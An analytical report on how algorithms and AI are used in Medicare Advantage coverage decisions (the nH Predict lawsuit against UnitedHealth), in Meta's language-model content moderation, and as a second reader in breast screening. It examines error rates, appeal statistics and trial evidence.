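UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and does not decide coverage. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its roughly 2,000 case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, can approve care but cannot deny it. When they are unsure whether a patient qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians called medical directors. The memorandum says that only a medical director can deny coverage, and must do so under Medicare's criteria,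 without relying on nH Predict.

If this is accurate, the forecast has never ended anyone's coverage by itself, but it could still have influenced the outcome. The memorandum acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies. A patient with a 17-day forecast is therefore likely to be reviewed sooner than one with a 30-day forecast. The target also discouraged coordinators from approving more days, which is the only decision they can make on their own.

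The evidence about the physicians is mixed. Former employees told Ross and Herman that medical directors deferred to the algorithm. When staff complained that one director kept overturning their recommendations, a supervisor replied that this physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." naviHealth said it was unaware of the complaint and that it trains its physicians to read the whole file.

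In at least one case, a physician did cite the forecast. A naviHealth medical director mentioned a 16.6-day forecast when concluding that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer qualified for care. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17, although she could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative." The denial happened in 2019, under another insurer's plan and before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, so it is weak evidence about what UnitedHealth's physicians do now.

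### What reversals on appeal can show

The best-known number in the dispute, a "90% error rate", comes from the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that the estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, filed against UnitedHealth. Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle, and UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home after about 19 days. The complaint alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. It makes the first claim "upon information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs believe it but do not know it first-hand.

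Even if both figures are right, 90% is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, not the share of all denials that were wrong. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. Nobody would have checked the other 99,800, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong. The appeals do little to narrow this range because people who appeal are not a random sample. They may have unusually strong cases or a relative with time to make the calls, while some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal.

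The complaint also takes its 0.2% figure from a different market, in a study of plans sold to individuals under the Affordable Care Act rather than Medicare Advantage plans. Potter (2026) gives more relevant numbers in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. By the same reasoning, the error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 98%. These numbers cover all insurers and all kinds of care, so they are weak evidence about nH Predict, but some 300,000 overturned denials in one year is a serious problem whatever the true rate.

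Appeals are also an imperfect ground truth. Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, lost her first two appeals against UnitedHealth before a judge ordered it to pay for her whole stay. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals and lost a third a few days later, so he lost his coverage even though 67% of his denials were reversed. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with meningitis.

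Measuring the real error rate would require independent clinicians to review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. They would also need to review a sample of approvals to see how often the insurer paid for days patients did not need.

### The lawsuit in 2026

No court has decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the remaining question is whether they did.

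In March, an *Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's design and purpose, but not its source code. The company must also produce performance and disciplinary records for its care coordinators and medical directors, going back to 2017. Those records could show how strictly managers enforced the targets. So far, the evidence on this comes mainly from former employees' accounts.

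UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, and notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request certification and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. These dates may have changed, because the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) of September 1 extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others.

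UnitedHealth could win on the contract claim by showing that a physician made every denial. Even with that human in the loop, the coordinators might not have been free to disagree with the forecast.

Some accounts confuse this case with the lawsuits over PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna. According to the complaint that Potter cites, PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second (the usual figure is 1.2 seconds per denial). Healthcare Dive reports that Cigna denies wrongdoing. Cigna's doctors allegedly approved denials without time to read the claims, whereas naviHealth's case managers knew their patients and say they risked their jobs by acting on what they knew.

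### Medicare's rules on algorithms

Nursing home patients had some protection from blanket rules long before nH Predict. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge held that they have a right to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy. Under rules that took effect in January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers must likewise base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's circumstances, and may not rely on an algorithm that ignores them.

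The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, told Ross and Herman that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. The agency can fine insurers that break the rules or stop them from enrolling new members. However, the fines are usually too small to matter, and the agency rarely halts enrolment.

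These requirements cover how an insurer makes decisions about patients but, as the agency described them, not how it evaluates its staff. An insurer could have a clinician reassess every patient before ending coverage and still mark that clinician down for every day beyond the forecast.

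## Social media moderation after the move to language models

naviHealth kept its case managers but pushed them to match a forecast. Social media companies are replacing many of their moderators outright with large language models, partly because the models apply rules more consistently. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says its models also make fewer mistakes than people. That may well be true on average, but Meta has published too little to show which languages and kinds of post it is true for.

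### OpenAI's argument in 2023

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) argued early on that human moderators label content inconsistently, because they may interpret a policy differently and some take longer than others to learn a change. A language model can apply a new policy as soon as it reads it, which OpenAI said would give "more consistent labels".

Policy experts first label a small "golden set" of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples using the written policy, without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguities in the policy and clarify them. They repeat the test until they are satisfied. OpenAI said this method cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours.

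This is a sensible way to write rules. Each disagreement may point to a fault in the policy, and someone has to decide what the policy should mean, as the trucking inspectors did when they agreed on a common formula. But the method treats the experts' answers as ground truth throughout. If the experts misunderstand a slang term, the finished policy will probably lead GPT-4 to misunderstand it every time.

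OpenAI also compared GPT-4 with two groups of human moderators. Despite its consistency, GPT-4 labelled posts only about as well as moderators with light training, and worse than experienced, well-trained ones. OpenAI recommended keeping people involved to check the results. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models are probably much better at this. But a claim that AI beats human moderators still depends heavily on which moderators the company tested.

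### How quickly Meta replaced human review

In May 2025 Meta said that language models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to the American public radio station WYSU (2025). Meta was also using them to clear posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rules, which left reviewers more time for likely violations. By December, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) had described a test in which the latest models were better at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities than Meta's existing combination of software and human review.

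Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (March 2026) that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Those vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said people would still evaluate the AI and play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

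By June, language models had replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta, and the company planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. These figures come from a Financial Times story summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which covers the same story, adds that contractors would be the first to lose work. The Financial Times's sources said the main aim was to save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denies this and says the aim is better quality.

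TikTok has made similar cuts. In August 2025 it put hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain at risk and said automation already handled more than 85% of its removals. TikTok planned to move some of the work to other European offices and outside contractors, so AI was not replacing all of these workers. The 85% figure does not measure accuracy, since it would be just as high if many of the removals were wrong.

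### Meta's deployment test

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains how the company decides whether an AI system is ready. Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and deploys the system only once it has consistently performed better than "our current methods".

Those are two different standards. Most likely, the experienced reviewers supply the correct answers, and the AI must match them more often than the existing mix of older software and ordinary reviewers does. If so, the AI cannot outscore the experienced reviewers, because every disagreement with them counts as an error by the AI. Passing the test would show that the AI imitates Meta's best reviewers better than the current system does.

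Outperforming the current system would still be a good reason to use the AI widely, since Meta's best reviewers cannot check billions of posts. But the current system is easy to beat if its reviewers are rushed or badly trained. Meta has outsourced much of this work to poorly paid contractors, and their working conditions may explain some of the AI's advantage. Better training and more time might narrow the gap.

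According to heise online, the models also learned partly from people's past decisions on appeals. Like Goldberg's models of psychologists, they may apply the reviewers' policy with less noise while keeping any misconceptions the reviewers shared. Slang and coded language change, so the models will need new examples, and Meta will have fewer people to provide them.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

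In November 2026 Meta told the Guardian that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, because a moderator who simply became stricter would find more violations but also remove more innocent posts. Doing better on both suggests that the AI is better at telling violations from innocent posts, provided the ground truth is sound.

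The improvement may still be modest. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of which break the rules. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the AI would correctly remove 990 posts and wrongly remove 87, so the share of removals that are wrong would fall from 10% to about 8%. That would help many people on a site as large as Facebook, but most of the wrongful removals would remain. In its statement, Meta does not give the human error rate or explain whether "mistakes" includes violations that a reviewer missed.

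An average can also hide groups for whom the AI is much worse. In this invented example, 90% of the posts are in languages the AI handles well:

| | Languages the AI handles well | Other languages | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Human error rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI error rate | 8% | 15% | 8.7% |
| Change in mistakes | 20% fewer | 50% more | 13% fewer |

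Meta could truthfully report a 13% drop in mistakes here even though people writing in the other languages would face 50% more mistakes. The same could happen with types of content if the AI were good at spotting scams but bad at judging satire. Meta has not broken down its 13% and 10% figures by language or type of content.

The more detailed results that Meta published in March all come from areas where the answer is usually a matter of fact, such as whether a site belongs to the sporting goods company. The assumption that each case has one right answer is reasonable there. Meta's systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes, and cut user reports of impersonation by over 80% for the most impersonated celebrities. It can be much harder to decide whether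 a joke about an ethnic group is hateful, and the announcement includes no comparable result for hate speech.

The scam result is a strong argument for adding the AI. To justify removing the reviewers, Meta would need to know how many violations and wrongful removals they catch that the AI misses. If they catch almost nothing extra, Meta can safely move them to other work, but if they catch several thousand extra scams a day, it should keep both the reviewers and the AI.

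It is also unclear which model the 13% and 10% figures describe. Meta called them the results of its "latest tests" in November, but the same figures had already appeared in June. By then, Meta had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder. Later tests may have happened to give the same results. But Reiter and colleagues found that hate speech labels can vary widely with the model and the set-up, so Meta would need to repeat the comparison after a switch.

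### Languages and dialects

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. That could be a major benefit, because even a mediocre model may be better than nothing in a language that none of a platform's moderators understood.

An AI can cover a language without moderating it well. If Meta has no experienced reviewers in a language, it can't compare the AI's decisions with theirs. It would have to recruit speakers to label a test set or rely on results from other languages.

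Dialects raise a similar problem within a single language. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that models trained on widely used data sets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The human labels in those data sets were part of the cause. People were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably written in.

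Ratings also vary with the raters' own beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Suppose five moderators review a post and only one knows the dialect it is written in. If that moderator correctly leaves it up and the other four remove it, treating the majority vote as the right answer means marking the best-informed moderator wrong. An AI trained on the majority's answers would then consistently remove similar posts.

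Current language models were trained on far more slang than any one moderator has seen, so they may handle dialects better than the 2019 models did. To test this, a company would need people who speak the dialect to provide the correct labels. If the reviewers scoring the test don't speak it, they could count the AI's correct decisions as errors.

### What Meta's staff told the Guardian

In interviews the Guardian published on November 25, 2026, Meta employees described a much worse situation than the company's averages suggest. Harrison Dupré reports that staff called the change a "mess" and said the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and so remove posts they shouldn't. Some teams had lost about half their staff. One employee said affected users now struggle to reach anyone who can help, even when they know someone at Meta.

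bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds a count from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. This is weak evidence about the AI. The group can count only the cases it hears about, more people may have started reporting them, and the figures do not show how many of the takedowns were mistakes.

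Meta replied with its 13% and 10% figures, pointed out that users can appeal, and called claims of political bias baseless. Its averages and the staff's accounts could both be accurate. Employees see individual failures, often on difficult cases, and cannot judge the overall error rate from them. They may also resent a change that eliminated their colleagues' jobs. But to rebut complaints about particular languages or difficult cases, Meta would need results for those posts rather than averages.

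The complaint about reaching a person is also about how long each mistake lasts, which a count of mistakes leaves out. If wrongful removals fall by 13% but each takes twice as long to reverse, posts spend 74% more time wrongly offline in total (0.87 × 2 = 1.74). A correction that arrives two weeks late may be nearly useless to someone who posts about an election or runs a shop on Instagram.

### When an AI hears the appeal

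Appeals are supposed to correct the AI's mistakes, but they are less likely to do so if another AI decides them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to challenge a mistaken ban is often through more AI. Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. Both could be true if an AI handles the early stages and many users never get past them. Meta does not say the same about appeals over individual posts, although the European Union's Digital Services Act forbids platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone.

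Consistency is a disadvantage in an appeal. A model that gives the same answer nearly every time will uphold most of its own decisions, including the wrong ones. A second reviewer is useful because they might judge the case differently.

Any error rate based on appeals also depends on who decides the appeals. Suppose a company wrongly removes 1,000 posts and every user appeals. If independent reviewers restore 700, the company records 700 mistakes. If the model that removed the posts decides the appeals and restores 50, the company records only 50, and its moderation looks far more accurate even though the original decisions were identical.

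Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes figures for appealed and restored posts. Meta restores posts after appeals, when it finds a mistake itself, and when circumstances change, so a restoration is not always an admission of error. As with insurance denials, appeal figures do not measure the error rate among decisions that nobody contests.

### Public accuracy figures

Meta publishes an estimate of how often its removals are correct, which it calls enforcement precision. Meta put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also says that mistaken removals were less than 0.1% of all content. But Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of posts and comments a quarter, and 0.1% of every 100 billion would be 100 million wrongful removals.

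Precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The rise on Instagram is some evidence for Meta's claims, because it came as the new systems were spreading. But the figures combine decisions by people, older software and language models, so they don't show which improved. Precision also doesn't count violations that stay up.

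Meta estimates how common those violations are by having reviewers label samples of content, so the results depend on who does the labelling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rising by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better training for reviewers and changes to how they work, which altered the labels it uses as ground truth.

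Meta now plans to use AI to help measure prevalence as well. This could make the estimates steadier and allow larger samples. But if similar models remove posts and measure what remains, both may miss the same violations. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a submission from a group that tracks online antisemitism, describes people using a juice box emoji to mean Jews. A model that did not detect this meaning could leave up a hateful post and then count it as harmless. Meta would need people to label part of the sample independently to find the error.

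Automated systems can also fail everywhere at once. Meta reports that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, though it does not attribute the bug to a language model. Human moderators make many mistakes too, but thousands of them are unlikely to start making the same new mistake at the same time.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. This could reveal some of the differences that Meta's global average hides, for example, if a model works well in German but badly in Maltese.

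The requirement covers only automated systems, so it does not produce a comparable error rate for people who judged the same posts. It also leaves out most of the world's languages, including Swahili and Bengali. The Act does not specify who should provide the correct answers, so a company could report high accuracy based on labels from its own AI.

### The Oversight Board's consultation

The Oversight Board is a body of outside experts that makes binding decisions on individual posts. After the March announcement, the board's co-chairs welcomed the possible benefits but urged Meta to publish the results of its testing and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wanted those results to show how the models perform across different cultures and conflict zones.

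In October the Oversight Board opened a public consultation on how companies should use language models for moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks how the models compare with existing software and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, and how to test and audit the systems. It plans to turn the answers into guidance for the whole industry.

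The Board will also draw on "early, confidential access" to Meta's deployment of its new system, so it may see evidence that outside researchers cannot. Its conclusions will be more useful if it can publish error rates by language and type of content, but the confidentiality may prevent that.

Political speech deserves a separate test. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) found that widely used models from five companies, including Meta, were significantly less likely to criticise restrictive political regimes. The study tested how the models write material such as flyers and poems, so it does not show that they moderate unfairly. But a model that is less likely to write criticism of a government might also remove too much of it, and a test that averages results across all kinds of posts could easily miss this.

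### Sparing people from traumatic material

The strongest reason to automate moderation is that the work can seriously harm the people who do it. Moderators may spend whole shifts watching killings and the sexual abuse of children. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report from the European legal non-profit ECNL, describes human moderators as vital for understanding context but acknowledges that the work often harms them psychologically.

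This argument holds even if the AI is only as accurate as people, because using it would spare thousands of moderators from this work. An AI slightly less accurate than people could also be worth using for some material, although missing a video of child abuse would harm the victim.

How much automation helps depends on which posts the company gives to the AI. Suppose a moderator reviews 500 posts a day and 25 of them are graphic. If the AI clears most of the harmless posts and sends the rest to people, the moderator might still review 500 posts a day, 100 of them graphic. The company would employ fewer moderators, and those who stayed would have a worse job.

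Meta says it will give AI the repetitive reviews of graphic content. That should avoid much of this problem, since moderators don't need to watch another copy of the same execution video to decide whether it breaks the rules. Harder cases will remain, such as footage of a massacre that could be either propaganda or evidence of a war crime. Companies can make these less harmful to review by blurring the images, muting the sound and limiting how many a moderator sees in a day.

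## Breast screening and the replacement of the second reader

When breast screening misses a cancer, the cancer is usually found within a few years, so researchers can check which readings were right. A social media company, by contrast, may never learn about a violation that both its AI and its moderators missed. The screening studies are good evidence that AI can do much of a second reader's work, but much weaker evidence for removing people altogether, because the large trials in Sweden, Germany, Norway and Britain all have at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

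### Double reading and arbitration

Many European screening programmes use double reading, in which two readers, usually radiologists, look at each mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) and independently decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a discussion or another reader settles the matter, a step called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall.

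In Kahneman's insurance audit, different prices for the same case were a sign that something was wrong, but in double reading, the programme uses disagreement to identify mammograms that need a closer look.

Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, studied 401,682 women screened at 22 English centres between 2012 and 2014. The two readers disagreed about whether to recall 14,262 of them. By the end of the next screening round, 680 of these women, or about 1 in 21, had been diagnosed with breast cancer, compared with 1 in 128 of the women both readers had cleared.

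In the same data, second readers flagged 418 women with cancer whom the first readers had cleared, along with 5,948 women without cancer. Arbitration then had to distinguish between the two groups. Some of the 418 cancers were found only at the next screening, so a flag did not always lead to an early diagnosis. Still, an AI that replaces the second reader has to make up for the cancers that reader would have flagged.

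### Where the English readers disagreed

The readers agreed on 93.6% of women at their first screening and 97.2% at later ones, when they could usually compare the new mammogram with an earlier one. They agreed less often on women who had cancer (about 90%) than on women who did not, which makes sense because most healthy breasts are easy to clear.

Agreement was lowest when both readers had a high recall rate. The extra women each reader recalled tended to be different, and most of them were healthy. English guidelines recommend pairing a reader who recalls many women with one who recalls few, although busy centres find this hard to arrange.

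### How rare recalls distort kappa

Cohen's kappa shows no difference between first and later screenings, even though the readers disagreed less than half as often at the later ones:

| | First screening | Later screenings |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers recall | 5,179 | 7,488 |
| Only one reader recalls | 5,542 | 8,720 |
| Neither reader recalls | 75,566 | 299,187 |
| Percentage agreement | 93.6% | 97.2% |
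| Agreement expected by chance | 83.3% | 92.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.62 |

At first screenings, the readers disagreed on 6.4% of women, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. At later screenings, they disagreed on 2.8%, compared with 7.2% expected by chance. This chance figure is lower because readers recall fewer women at later screenings. The ratio of observed to chance disagreement is about 0.38 in both cases, so kappa, which is 1 minus that ratio, is 0.62.

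This effect can reverse a comparison. At first screenings, the readers agreed less often about women with cancer (89.8%) than about women without it (93.6%), but kappa was higher for the women with cancer, at 0.79 against 0.59. The readers recalled more than half of the women with cancer, so chance agreement was 52%, compared with 84% for women without cancer.

Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable for screening and recommend percentage agreement or coefficients that depend less on how common recalls are. But percentage agreement still overstates readers' skill when one answer dominates. A second reader who cleared every woman at later screenings without looking would have agreed with the first reader 96.1% of the time, about one percentage point less than the real second readers did. That reader's kappa would be 0. A better measure is the number of cancers each reader catches,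 which can be counted in breast screening.

### AI as the second reader

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on the mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres. They already had both human readers' original decisions, which they used for the human arm. For the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's, which came with boxes around any suspicious areas.

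Earlier studies had mostly simulated arbitration. Warren and colleagues recruited 22 readers, who arbitrated 8,732 cases in pairs under their own centres' rules. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every recall. The pairs could see which opinions came from the AI. Their decisions did not affect the women's care, because the mammograms were years old.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
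|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women cleared after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Cases that needed arbitration | 3,449 | 5,283 |

The share of cancers recalled looks low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including many that the original readers could not realistically have found.

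The AI arm was non-inferior, meaning it was very unlikely to be worse than the human arm by more than a preset margin of 5 percentage points. That margin is generous, since a loss of 5 points would mean catching about a tenth fewer cancers than two human readers do. The result was much better than required, with a confidence interval for the difference that ran from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.2.

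### What happened to the AI's warnings

Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged about a third of the cancers that the original screening had missed, more than twice as many as the human arm. The arbitrators removed most of this advantage, and the AI arm ultimately recalled only 8–9% of these cancers, compared with 5–6% in the human arm.

The human readers overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who had cancer and 2,307 who did not, so 96% of their overrides were correct. They avoided about 25 unnecessary recalls for each cancer they dismissed. If missing a cancer is more than about 25 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, these overrides did more harm than good.

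The real trade-off was probably more favourable to the arbitrators. The AI had marked the wrong place for 36 of the 84 dismissed cancers with a known location, so a recall might not have found those tumours. Accepting all 2,400 recalls would also have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%.

Some of the dismissed warnings were still missed chances to detect cancer. The arbitrators looked at women's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with half of all the AI-arm cases that went to arbitration, so the arbitrators may have overruled the AI because they saw no change. Extra boxes may also have distracted them, and only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before. An AI that uses earlier mammograms and explains its warnings better might persuade arbitrators more often when it is right.

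A companion study of the same system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), covered 115,973 mammograms. On its own, the AI caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but cleared slightly fewer healthy women. When the researchers ran it at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its recall threshold because the new mammograms differed from the old ones. An AI can apply a threshold consistently and still recall too many or too few women if the threshold doesn't suit the images.

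### AI as the first reader

In Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI read first and a person could correct it. The study used mammograms from 220 women, who had 95 cancers between them. Four radiologists, acting as second readers, saw the marks of a first reader, either an AI or one of five other radiologists. The researchers randomized whether the first reader was the AI or a radiologist, and whether they told the second reader which it was.

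These second readers were fairly good at resisting wrong AI advice, which has misled radiologists in other experiments. Their odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a radiologist. This may be because the AI's mistakes were easier to spot, rather than because the readers trusted it less. Many of its false alarms were harmless calcium deposits, and the readers dismissed 63% of the larger deposits. In half of the cases, the readers did not know whether the marks came from an AI.

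Knowing who had read first seemed to help second readers correct errors. They did so in 19.1% of cases when the researchers told them who that was, and in 13.6% when the researchers did not.

Even so, the second readers did not fully correct the AI's extra mistakes. Their final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The AI raised many more false alarms, clearing 71.5% of the healthy cases by itself, compared with 84.5% for the radiologists. A more accurate AI, or the same one with a stricter threshold, could reverse this result.

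Across all 1,760 readings, the second readers changed the first reader's answer 281 times and were right 213 times, an override precision of 76%. But almost 40% of the women had cancer, compared with less than 1% in ordinary screening, so the readers had good reason to suspect it. They would have recalled about a fifth of women in a normal population, several times the usual rate. They might behave quite differently in a real clinic.

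### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI-supported group, AI estimated the risk of cancer in each mammogram. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with help from the AI's findings.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse, and it did, with a confidence interval that excluded an increase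 of more than 18% in the rate.

Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Radiologists did 44% less reading with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026).

These results justify removing the second reader from most mammograms, at least in a programme like Sweden's, because screening worked as well or better without one, not because the AI was more consistent. But the trial took away one reader and also gave the other an AI assistant, so the remaining radiologist may have contributed a good deal to the higher catch rate.

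### Cancers found with and without the AI in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose whether to use the AI. The AI tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal, and its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they cleared a mammogram that it rated highly suspicious.

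The programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, and its recall rate was slightly lower with AI. These figures depend on a large statistical correction. Before it, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The correction was needed because some radiologists used the AI software for mammograms it had tagged normal and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Several alternative analyses gave results close to the corrected figures, but a randomised trial like MASAI avoids the problem.

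PRAIM is especially useful because it counted what the AI and the radiologists each added. The AI checked the radiologists' readings and showed a safety-net alert for 2,233 mammograms. The radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them and found 204 cancers they would otherwise have missed.

The radiologists also caught some of the AI's errors, finding 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that the AI had tagged normal. These were marginal catches, errors that a reviewer detects and no other check does. To find them, the radiologists recalled 1,905 women, so about 1 recall in 95 led to a cancer diagnosis. Among the other women in the AI group, about 1 recall in 6 did.

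Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms the AI tagged normal. Radiologists would have done 57% fewer readings. The programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than it did without AI and recalled 15% fewer women. This is a strong argument for letting AI clear some mammograms alone.

However, 20 may understate what radiologists can add. They could see the "normal" tag, and typically spent 16 seconds on a tagged mammogram, compared with 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the AI had rated normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. The numbers are small and the groups were not random, so this difference may mean little. But a programme that wants to know what its radiologists add should measure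 it with the tag hidden.

Eisemann and colleagues also summarise ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that more directly tested replacing one reader. One radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did and recalled 4% fewer women.

### How much time AI saves

The shortage of radiologists gives screening programmes a practical reason to want this to work. Warren and colleagues note that Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and that forecasts put the shortfall at 40% by 2028. According to AJMC (2026), Gommers said the MASAI results might justify using AI to relieve the pressure on radiologists, which could shorten patients' waiting times.

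Replacing one of the two readers with AI may save only a small share of radiologists' time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated that Norway's radiologists spent 6.5 person-years reading screening mammograms in 2024. Replacing one reader would save about 3.3 person-years, which is half of the reading but only 4.5% of radiologists' total work at the country's breast centres. The share is small because reading is quick (the researchers allowed a minute for each mammogram) and radiologists spend most of their time on other work.

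Each recall takes much longer, about an hour of a radiologist's time. Norway recalled 3.2% of the women it screened. On the researchers' assumptions, a rise to about 4.9% would wipe out the saving. Arbitration also takes time, and in the London study it rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time still fell by 44% and 36%.

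An AI that replaces a reader but raises many false alarms could leave radiologists with more work. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* (2026) welcomes Britain's new trial of AI but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Later cancers as ground truth

Unlike appeals or a company's own labels, later cancers provide a ground truth that does not depend on what the readers thought. If a radiologist and an AI both clear a woman who has a tumour, it will often grow until she feels a lump or the next screening finds it, and a biopsy can confirm the cancer. Researchers can then count the error even though both readers missed it. They can also credit a radiologist who disagreed with the AI and was right.

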